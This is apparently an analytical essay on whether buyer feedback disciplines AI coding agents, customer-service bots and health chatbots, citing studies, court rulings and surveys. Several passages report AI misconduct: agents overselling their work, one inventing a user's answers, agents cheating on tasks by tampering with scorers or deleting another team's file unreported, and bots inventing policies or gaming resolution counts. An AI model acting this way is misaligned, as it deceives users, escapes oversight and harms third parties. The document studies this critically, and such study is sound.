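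Reviewers caught these faults before anyone merged the code, so the gap between tests and reviewers is not in itself bad news for market discipline. Vendors even seem to fix what reviewers dislike. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many failures moved from failing the tests to merely having poor style, and the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in style. But a buyer who accepts whatever passes the tests also gets the half that reviewers would reject, and gives the vendor no reason to improve it.

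In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for structural faults that make software harder to change later. They wrote 21 small programming projects and gave them to 23 combinations of models and tools. They used hidden tests to check whether the new code worked and a second set of hidden checks to examine how the assistant had built it. In one task, the assistant had to extend an addition function to more types of number in three steps. Seventeen of the 23 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type, which works but requires another copy for every type added later.

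Of 483 results, 64 (13 per cent) worked correctly but failed the structural checks. These made up about a quarter of the results that passed the tests. The assistants solved 21 per cent of the tasks with several steps, where an early design mistake carried over into later work, compared with 54 per cent of the single-step tasks. Zhu and colleagues designed the projects to make shortcuts tempting, so the failure rates will be higher than in everyday work, and some programmers would see nothing wrong with four short copies of an addition function. Even so, bad structure usually causes trouble months later, when a simple change turns out to need edits in a dozen places.

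### What happens after the merge

Several studies from 2026 looked for signs that people were undoing and repairing agents' code in the months after it was added, and mostly did not find them. One might expect such rework if agents were filling projects with hidden faults.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, collected 37,623 pull requests from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. Five commercial agents opened most of them, and humans opened 4,027. Kraishan then followed, over the next 90 days, the 26,283 merged pull requests that had full records. In the table below, a revert is a change that undoes an earlier one.

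| Author | Share of pull requests merged | Reverted within 90 days of merging | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 495 |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 76 |
| Humans | 76% | 11.5% | 52 |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from humans, in opposite directions. The choice of product mattered more than whether a person or a machine wrote the code. That is a reason to hope that buyers will reward the better vendors, since a team can count its own reverts.

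Agents also did well on security. Kraishan searched the code added in 8,933 pull requests for "security smells", patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written into the program. At least one appeared in 2.9 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 per cent of the humans'. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5 per cent, though its pull requests were several times as long as any other group's, so each was more likely to contain a smell.

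These results are consistent with the maintainers' harsh verdicts. Project reviewers had already rejected a large share of the agents' work before the 90 days began, apparently including much of Copilot's. Codex's low revert rate may also be partly due to earlier screening, because its users normally review the work before opening a pull request. People also choose which tasks to give an agent and may keep the difficult ones for themselves.

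Ninety days is long enough to notice a change that breaks the program, but a security hole can go unnoticed until an attacker looks for it, perhaps years later. The study identified reverts by the wording of the message attached to a later change, so it missed cases where somebody rewrote the bad code without saying so.

Similarly, pattern matching can find a password in a program's text, but not a check that the programmer forgot to write. A medical website could let any logged-in patient open any other patient's file without its code containing a suspicious phrase. The agents' advantage came mainly from two smells, written-in passwords and commands that execute text as code. Both are well known and easy to search for, so vendors can train agents to avoid them and buyers can notice them. The result therefore shows that agents avoid visible faults better than people do, but not how they compare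 on other faults.

Two other studies followed the code for longer. In one, Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests for at least five months. With each pull request weighted equally, people later changed or deleted 28 per cent of the agents' lines and 34.5 per cent of the humans'. With each line weighted equally, a few enormous pull requests dominated and the difference was no longer statistically significant. If the agents' code had contained more hidden defects, bug fixes should have made up a larger share of the later changes to it. The share was 35.6 per cent for agents' code and 32.5 per cent for human code, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

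In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes. Over the whole period, bug fixes made up 12 per cent of changes to the agents' files and 17 per cent of changes to the human files. Sawada and colleagues warn against reading this as proof of quality, because programmers may avoid code they find hard to understand and some of the files may rarely run. They also cite earlier work by He and colleagues, who found that projects had 30 per cent more warnings from automatic code checkers and 41 per cent more complex code after adopting coding agents.

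The studies are fairly strong evidence against the fear that agents write throwaway code, but they are weaker than three independent confirmations because all of them drew on AIDev, a single collection of pull requests from late 2024 to mid-2025. Popular open-source projects also have volunteers who care about the code and strangers who can inspect it, while a small company's private billing system may have neither.

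Delay causes a further problem for buyers, because vendors replace their models every few months. A team that discovers in 2028 that a 2025 model left a hole in its login system can't stop buying that model, which will have been off the market for years. It can hold a grudge against the vendor, but the newer product may be much better or may have the same weakness, and the old hole is poor evidence either way. For the same product, then, the five conditions give quite different ratings depending on the fault:

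| Condition | Code that fails when it runs | Latent security or design fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fast verifiable feedback | Strong | Weak |
| Attributability | Strong | Partial: records survive, but many people may have edited the code since |
| Repeat use | Strong | Partial: buyers return often, but to a different model |
| Bounded damage | Strong, if the team can undo the change | Partial: a leak can harm people who never chose the product |
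| Competent evaluators | Strong | Partial: able reviewers see only some of the code |

### Does competition remove false reports of success?

Users rarely inspect everything an agent has done. They read its final message, which may include claims that the feature works and the tests pass. If those claims are false, the buyer loses the quick feedback that makes coding look like the domain where the market best disciplines AI products.

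In August 2026, researchers published an analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from their own work. An AI judge compared what each agent told its user with the session's records and looked for "overselling", meaning statements that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better checked than it was. The judge rated overselling as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, and found severe cases in 1.8 per cent of the public sessions.

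If that rate held generally, a programmer who ran ten sessions a day would meet a severe case about once a week. In one example, an agent was supposed to interview its user about a planned feature, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen blank answers. The agent filled in a specific choice for each and saved them as the user's decisions. The user noticed because they did not remember answering any questions. A user has no such clue when an agent falsely reports that the tests have passed, but could check by running them again.

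The judge was a language model, and the researchers reviewed only some of its decisions by hand. They warn against using the data to rank products, because people gave different models different kinds of work.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks in the same 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

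Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion gave the user the requested space but harmed the other team.

Competition hasn't eliminated cheating, since products at both ends of this range are on sale at the same time, but it may be reducing it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, while Google's Gemini 4 models, at between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent, all cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are rough. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5. Competition may also not explain the decline, because vendors have their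 own reasons to reduce cheating, including that their engineers use the same agents.

The tracker has no sales figures, so it can't show whether the products that cheat most lose customers because of it. A buyer might reasonably choose a model that cheats more if it is cheaper and the work is easy to check. Before the tracker appeared, buyers would have struggled to compare products on cheating, because most public safety figures came from the developers themselves. Gray Swan is an outside source of information that could make buyer feedback more effective. It pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, which may give it a conflict of interest.

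The complaints that users post give some idea of what they notice unaided. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from GitHub and two discussion sites, sorted into categories by a language model. Overeagerness, where an agent does more than the user asked, accounts for 1,566 reports and destructive actions for 622, while only 217 concern reward hacking and 45 concern tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and a single report can fall into several categories. Test tampering may be rare, but the low count is also consistent with users missing most cases, because a weakened test still shows as passing and is harder to notice than a deleted folder.

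### Who still reads the code?

Most of the favorable findings so far depend on skilled people reviewing agents' code. The maintainers who rejected half of the test-passing fixes had read them, and reviewers had filtered the code in the maintenance studies. If the amount of code grows faster than the number of people able to review it, buyers will lose this protection even if the products don't change.

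It is hard to tell from public records how much agent-written code people merge unread. Kraishan had review data for 51 per cent of Copilot's pull requests and only 5 per cent of Codex's, but a missing record doesn't prove that nobody read the code. A Codex user, for instance, may have read it before opening the pull request. Copilot's pull requests with review data received an average of 3.6 human reviews and 4.0 automated ones. Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for the first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents', probably because Claude Code's pull requests were so long. Kraishan concludes that human attention is becoming the scarce resource.

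Some evidence points the other way. In the projects that Sawada and colleagues studied, people made 83 per cent of the later changes to files that agents had created. Programmers were therefore still working with this code up to January 2026, and somebody who has to extend a badly designed file will learn that it is. But they will learn this later than a reviewer would, and may not remember or care which product wrote the file.

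A growing number of users may never have been able to review code. Someone who can't program can ask an agent for an online shop and see that the pages load and the payments arrive, but can't tell whether the shop stores its customers' addresses safely. For this buyer, the visible part of the program is an experience good and the rest is a credence good, like the mechanic's repair. If such buyers become a large share of the market, vendors will gain less from quality that only programmers can see.

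AI could plausibly do the reviewing, particularly if the reviewer comes from a different vendor with no stake in the result, and AI reviewers are improving. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic ran its own automated reviewer on the faulty changes to see whether it could have caught the bug that deleted the model's reasoning. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug. Opus 4.6 missed it, so a team relying on that model's review would not have been warned about the bug.

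## Who bears the cost when a customer-service bot gets it wrong?

A programmer who dislikes a coding assistant can stop using it, but an airline passenger with a question about a refund has to deal with whatever support bot the airline has installed. The airline pays for the bot, so the vendor loses money only if the airline switches to another product. Whether bad answers hurt the vendor therefore depends on whether customers stay with the company and whether the company keeps the bot.

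The quality of a customer-service bot's answers has little effect on which airline a traveller chooses or whether the airline uses the bot. A traveller picks an airline for its price, route and departure time, and may need its support once in several years. The airline sees straight away how much the bot saves in wages, but it may never find out which passengers left because of a wrong answer. Its incentive to prevent mistakes depends largely on who pays for them.

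### An airline disowns its chatbot

The best-known dispute over a customer-service bot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a reduced bereavement fare from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November.

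Air Canada wouldn't pay. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the bot. Moffatt then brought a claim without a lawyer. The tribunal treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
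- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- Relying on it caused Moffatt a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, he reasoned, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found all five elements and awarded 650.88 dollars in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in fees, a total of 812.02. (The damages should have been 20 dollars higher, because the decision contains two ten-dollar slips in adding up the fares.)

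Moffatt's complaint was enough to make the airline promise to correct its chatbot, a year before the ruling. Getting the money took 15 months and a tribunal case. Moffatt had a screenshot and the patience to pursue a few hundred dollars, but many people would have given up.

The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The lawyer Barry Sookman points out that the tribunal barely explained why Air Canada had been negligent. The airline hadn't described how it tested the chatbot, and apparently didn't rely on any disclaimer. He later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the chatbot was not built with AI.

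### Later rulings

A German case from 2026 involved an AI chatbot that Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments, had on its website to answer questions and book appointments. In April 2025, the chatbot described the company's two managing directors, who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", as medical specialists in answer to three questions. Neither man had completed specialist training, and two of the titles it used don't exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

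Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sent Aesthetify a warning letter a week later. The company switched the bot off at once, then added an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist doctor. But it refused to sign a binding promise or to pay 260 euros towards the cost of the letter, and the association sued.

Aesthetify argued that the bot worked autonomously, that another firm had built it, and that the material behind it contained nothing false about the doctors. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company in May 2026. The court reasoned that Aesthetify controlled what the bot told customers, and cited how easily the company had corrected it. Aesthetify could be fined up to 250,000 euros for each further culpable violation. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026)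 lists the ruling as not yet final, because the court allowed an appeal.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be starting to hold companies strictly liable, in effect, for what chatbots on their own websites tell customers. The law firm knew of no similar US decision as of June 2026. However, a California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or partly someone else's fault.

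A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A user named Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang produced evidence against this claim, the chatbot promised compensation if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI can't make a legally binding promise and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make promises on its behalf, as Sixth Tone reported. According to Gowling WLG, neither side appealed, and Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault. The ruling may not extend to a shop's own support bot, because the shop uses it to speak to customers on its behalf.

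Tsoy's model of vendors and deployers assumes that every accident costs the deployer money. The Canadian and German rulings make that assumption more realistic for errors that somebody notices and can prove. The rulings don't directly make the bot's vendor pay, so the vendor bears a cost only if the deployer demands compensation or a better product.

### Cursor's invented policy

An error by the customer-support bot for Cursor, the coding assistant, was corrected much faster in April 2025. Some users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, a bot called "Sam" replied by email that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a "core security feature", a policy that didn't exist.

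The user posted the story on Reddit and Hacker News, two sites popular with programmers, and others joined in. Within hours Michael Truell, the company's cofounder, replied, "We have no such policy", as eWeek reported. He apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

The effect on sales is unclear. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, describes a wave of cancellations, while Creative Collaboration's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) mentions threats to cancel, and neither gives a number. Still, the threat evidently got a founder's attention without the involvement of a court or regulator.

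Much of the early anger was about the policy, which users believed was real. They learned that the bot had made it up only after Truell replied. If the bot had invented a rule that nobody minded, customers would have had little reason to post about it, and the company might not have found out. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) observes that an invented policy looks genuine when it comes through a company's own support channel.

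Cursor's customers were also unusually well placed to catch the error. They all used the same product, many had the same problem in the same week, and they talked to each other in public. They could also cancel and switch to a rival. By contrast, someone disputing a claim with an insurer has a problem that other customers can't easily compare with their own, and may be unable to switch insurers until the contract ends.

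### Giving up on the bot is not leaving the company

Many customers do react to a bad bot. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Only 27 per cent said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Seven per cent had used one in their most recent dealings with customer service, though 49 per cent would have been willing to if the company had offered it.

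The other 73 per cent would not necessarily take their business elsewhere. Someone who gives up on a bank's chatbot usually still has an account at the bank. That customer may phone instead, and the bank then pays for a call that the bot was supposed to save. These calls give the company feedback as the bot's buyer, because a bot that sends everyone to the phone is not worth buying. But this works only if customers can reach a person. If the phone number is hard to find, some will drop the matter, at no immediate cost to the company.

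The 27 per cent figure also measures stated intent, which Gartner itself warns is a poor guide to what customers do when they need help. The firm has a commercial interest too. It sells advice to customer-service managers, who are more likely to buy advice about bots if they worry about them, and it published the survey two months before its conference for those managers. The figures are still worth considering, but one survey from a company in this position is modest evidence.

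It also found that customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot, which may matter more for market discipline. A passenger who asks ChatGPT about an airline's refund rules has chosen that product and can easily stop using it. OpenAI also saves nothing when the airline refuses a refund. An outside tool can't issue the refund and may get the rules wrong, but it could lead customers to question a refusal they would otherwise have accepted.

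### Why two companies reconsidered

If customers punish companies for bad bots, we would expect some companies to go back to human staff. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example. It had said its chatbot did the work of 700 people and cut the average time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to two. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much focus on cost had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person.

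The change was small. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Klarna had taken on two freelance support agents under the new scheme and still wasn't replacing most employees who left. Siemiatkowski clarified his comments later that month, and March (2025) describes the result in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* as a refinement of the strategy. By November the bot was doing the work of 853 people and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025).

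It is hard to tell how much customers caused even this adjustment. Goldman quotes an executive who attributed it to complaints about false answers. But Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot, praised it for not making things up. He found it underwhelming because it recited documentation and quickly passed him to a person. Siemiatkowski told Reuters (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025) that investors would care about growth and about what the company offered its customers, so he may have acted on losses he expected.

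Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) shows active customers rising from 111 million to 120 million in a year. We can learn little about the bot from this growth, because people choose Klarna mainly to pay for things, and many come across it at a shop's checkout.

At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the pressure came from employees. In 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to handle them. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. Customers' continued calls provided some of the evidence, but the union used it to change the bank's mind. Without a union, customers would probably have faced longer queues.

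### Promising too much and refusing too much

Air Canada's chatbot offered a customer money that the airline did not want to pay, and a Toronto car dealer had a similar problem in 2026. Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto to buy back his car, and the dealer's bot, "Quinn", texted him an offer of 27,162.79 Canadian dollars (Harris, 2026, *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot*). The dealer withdrew the offer but reinstated it after CBC News called. According to The Drive, a sales manager said the bot had mistaken the amount Giacomelli owed on the car for the amount the dealer would pay.

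When a bot mistakenly promises a customer something, the error gets noticed because the customer has the promise in writing and a reason to insist on it. The company must either pay or defend a refusal, and either one gives it a reason to fix the bot.

Suppose an airline's bot wrongly tells a passenger that a refundable ticket is non-refundable. If the passenger believes it, the airline keeps the money and nobody records an error.

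In a hypothetical case, a bot wrongly refuses refunds to 100 customers who are each owed 200 dollars. Twenty of them object and get their money, and handling each objection costs 10 dollars in staff time. The company keeps 16,000 dollars from the other 80 and spends 200 dollars on the objections. If each customer is worth 300 dollars in future profit, the company loses money overall only if at least 53 of the 100 leave. If the bot had instead wrongly granted 100 refunds of 200 dollars, the company would have lost 20,000 dollars and would probably have investigated.

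Even without intending to, a company that fixes every error it finds will make its bot stingier over time, because it will find more of the errors that favor customers. Some companies may also instruct the bot to protect revenue. Most of the models in *The Missing Red Line* sometimes harmed users under instructions of that kind.

The Aesthetify case complicates the contrast because that bot also promised too much, but its mistake could attract patients by exaggerating the doctors' qualifications. Patients would have struggled to detect the error from the results of treatment, and a consumer association caught it. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the company gains or loses by the mistake. Even a mistake that restricts customers can hurt the company if they leave over the supposed rule, as happened to Cursor.

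These cases can't show which kind of error is more common. A wrongful refusal becomes a news story or a lawsuit only if the customer learns that it was wrong, so public cases will under-represent wrongful refusals.

| Condition | Bot promises money the company doesn't owe | Bot refuses money the company does owe |
|---|---|---|
| Fast verifiable feedback | Partial: the error appears when the customer claims | Weak: many customers never find out |
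| Attributability | Strong: a transcript or screenshot proves it | Strong, if anyone checks the transcript |
| Repeat use | Partial: customers choose the company for other reasons | Partial, for the same reason |
| Bounded damage | Strong: usually the price of a purchase | Partial: small for a ticket, serious for an insurance claim |
| Competent evaluators | Strong: the company knows its policy and wants to enforce it | Partial: staff could judge but have little reason to look |

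### Who decides that a case is resolved?

Some vendors charge for each case their bot resolves instead of charging a fixed subscription. This should reward good answers, since the vendor earns nothing when a conversation ends with a call to a human agent. It also makes the definition of "resolved" important.

Intercom, which sells a support bot called Fin, introduced a price of 99 cents per resolution in 2023. It counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help. The second rule includes customers who were helped but didn't say so, as most don't, but it also includes customers who gave up. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, warns that a customer who leaves can look like a success.

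Under such a rule, a case counts as resolved when a passenger believes a false refusal and closes the chat window. The vendor collects its fee, and the airline keeps the fare. A bot can also raise its resolution rate by making it tedious to reach a person, which would be a form of reward hacking.

The deployer has a reason to challenge inflated counts of resolved cases, since it pays for them. It can check whether customers whose cases were marked resolved phone again within a week. That would catch answers that failed to solve the problem, but not wrong refusals that customers accepted. To find those, someone who knows the policy would have to check a sample of the bot's refusals. The deployer would be paying mainly to learn that it owes customers money, so a regulator may have to require the audit.

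Lawmakers have so far concentrated on making human staff easier to reach. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer who asks for a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) adds that the company can schedule the conversation within one business day. The rule should strengthen buyer feedback, because companies will have to pay staff to deal with more of the customers their bots fail. It won't help customers who believe a bot's wrong answer and so don't ask for a person.

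## Can people tell whether a chatbot's health advice was good?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a stomach ache has no document to check the answer against, unlike an airline passenger who asks about refunds and can look up the policy. The stomach ache will also probably clear up in a few days whatever the chatbot said. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models advise patients on seeking care, cites a poll in which 32 per cent of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor.

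Health advice is close to a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. Most everyday complaints clear up without treatment, so people often recover even after bad advice. Any harm it causes may come late. A person who wrongly hears that a changing mole is harmless may not find out for years, and by then the disease, the patient's own delays and any doctors involved may all have contributed to the outcome. Patients also never see how they would have done on different advice. Medical researchers get around this by giving two similar groups different treatments and comparing the results, which one patient can't do.

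### Why recovery is weak evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about stomach pain. The pain will pass on its own for 950 of them, and the other 50 have an infection that needs treatment. The chatbot tells everyone to rest at home. Of the 50 with an infection, 40 recover anyway and 10 end up in hospital. If everyone who recovers at home rates the chatbot well, it gets good ratings from 990 of the 1,000 users, including 80 per cent of those it advised wrongly.

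Users who recover learn almost nothing about whether the advice was right. Before the outcome is known, the advice has a 95 per cent chance of being right. Among the 990 people who recovered, it was right for 950, or 96 per cent.

Suppose a more careful rival sends all 50 infected people to a doctor, along with 200 others who didn't need to go. Nobody ends up in hospital. But if one in ten of those 200 complains about the wasted trip, the careful chatbot gets 20 complaints and the careless one gets 10. If everyone who complains also leaves, the chance that carefulness drives a customer away (*r* in the earlier model) is 0.02, and the chance that carelessness does (*q*) is 0.01. A vendor choosing between the two chatbots by their ratings would pick the careless one.

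Different numbers could reverse this, or a newspaper story linking the illness of one of the ten hospital patients to the advice.

### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on how people use medical advice from chatbots comes from a randomised trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly develops a terrible headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from caring for themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each consulted a different AI model, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

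The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 45 per cent. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

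The models did not always convey what they knew. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, the other was told to lie down in a dark room, and neither could see the other's answer.

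The models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants' final lists were 38.7 per cent correct, so their own judgment added very little. One participant trusted the AI because it "seemed pretty confident". A few did better, including one who held back a detail and used it to check the model's suggestions.

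The trial ran from August to October 2024 and used three models that are far behind today's. Newer ones may ask better questions and so lose less information. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and people in real pain might take more or less care. Still, a better model doesn't necessarily make its users better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and buyer feedback depends on that skill.

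Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested the skill more directly in a set of experiments reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a medical website. Four physicians rated 56 per cent of the answers as highly accurate and the rest as low in accuracy. The researchers then showed 300 people without medical training a selection of these answers mixed with answers from doctors.

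Participants did about as well as chance when guessing whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and they were as confident when wrong as when right. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers and were inclined to follow them, even when the advice could have harmed them. Accuracy may have affected the ratings somewhat, because the high-accuracy AI answers scored above the doctors'. The low-accuracy group also included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate, and a current model would produce fewer low-accuracy answers.

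People can benefit from good advice without being able to recognise it. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom-assessment tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use healthcare more appropriately. These benefits are a good reason to build such tools, but patients who can't tell good tools from bad ones will do little to keep the bad ones off the market.

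### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Within days, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York were testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently to seek care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. According to the study log, the underlying model was gpt-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5.

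News reports said that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52 per cent of emergencies, a figure based on 64 answers about only two illnesses. It underrated the urgency of a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In a further test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and a torn aorta, it sent the patient to the emergency department all 128 times. Among patients who could safely have stayed at home, it told 65 per cent to see a doctor.

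The dangerous errors occurred in less obvious emergencies, where patients are less likely to recognize bad advice, and this weakens market discipline. A patient with an unmistakable emergency might ignore a chatbot that advised waiting. But in the asthma case, ChatGPT Health often cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign, and a worried patient could easily have found that convincing.

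OpenAI replied that people are meant to give ChatGPT Health more context through follow-up questions, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. The company also said that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving the product's safety.

The first objection has some support. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six newer general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. On the emergency cases, the models recommended too little urgency 17 per cent of the time when they had to pick a letter, as in the original test, and 50 per cent of the time when they answered patient-style messages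 in prose. In all the prose failures, the models recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the scale counted as one step short of an emergency.

In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Three models chose the letter for emergency care in at most 6 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care every time when they answered in prose. The 52 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots fail real patients.

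Even a physician found the answers hard to grade. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked the physician to review a sample weighted towards disputed answers. In 15 cases where the physician had disagreed with the other judges or the answer key, the physician's own recommendation matched the key only six times. The physician had the full written case, whereas a patient who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up usually knows only that they feel better.

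### What a second opinion reveals

Optimists can reply that many people later see a doctor and can compare the diagnosis with what the chatbot said. In a March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, 42 per cent of people who had asked AI about their physical health never followed up with a professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. More than half therefore had a chance to check the advice, which is a lot for something close to a credence good, meaning one whose quality is hard to judge even after use.

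However, the people who see a doctor are a misleading sample. In the invented example, the careless chatbot told everyone to rest, and most recovered and had no reason to see a doctor. Doctors would see the ten who ended up in hospital. The careful chatbot sent 250 people to a doctor, who would find that 200 of them didn't need to come. A vendor that relied only on these visits would count 200 mistakes for the careful chatbot and 10 for the careless one.

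People with the least access to doctors have the least chance to check a chatbot's advice. KFF recalled in June that, in the same poll, 19 per cent of those who had used AI for health information said being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for doing so. KFF also found that most people who get health information from AI or social media are confident they can tell true from false, and suggested this may be why few verify the information. But when KFF asked about chatbots in 2024, half of AI users lacked that confidence.

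Distrust doesn't necessarily make people stop using a chatbot. In a 2026 Gallup poll reported by PBS, people who had recently used AI for health information were split almost evenly between trusting its accuracy, distrusting it and doing neither. Some of those who distrust it may check its answers carefully. But 22 per cent of Americans told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for health partly because they are cheap or free, and some people may prefer an answer they doubt to a medical bill.

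A second opinion works best for long-standing, unexplained illnesses. If a chatbot suggests a rare disease and a blood test confirms it, the patient knows the advice was good and may tell many people. Bean and colleagues note that such stories are now common. These stories reward vendors whose chatbots can diagnose puzzling illnesses, which is a different skill from recognising when an ordinary asthma attack is getting worse.

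### Better diagnosis without better feedback

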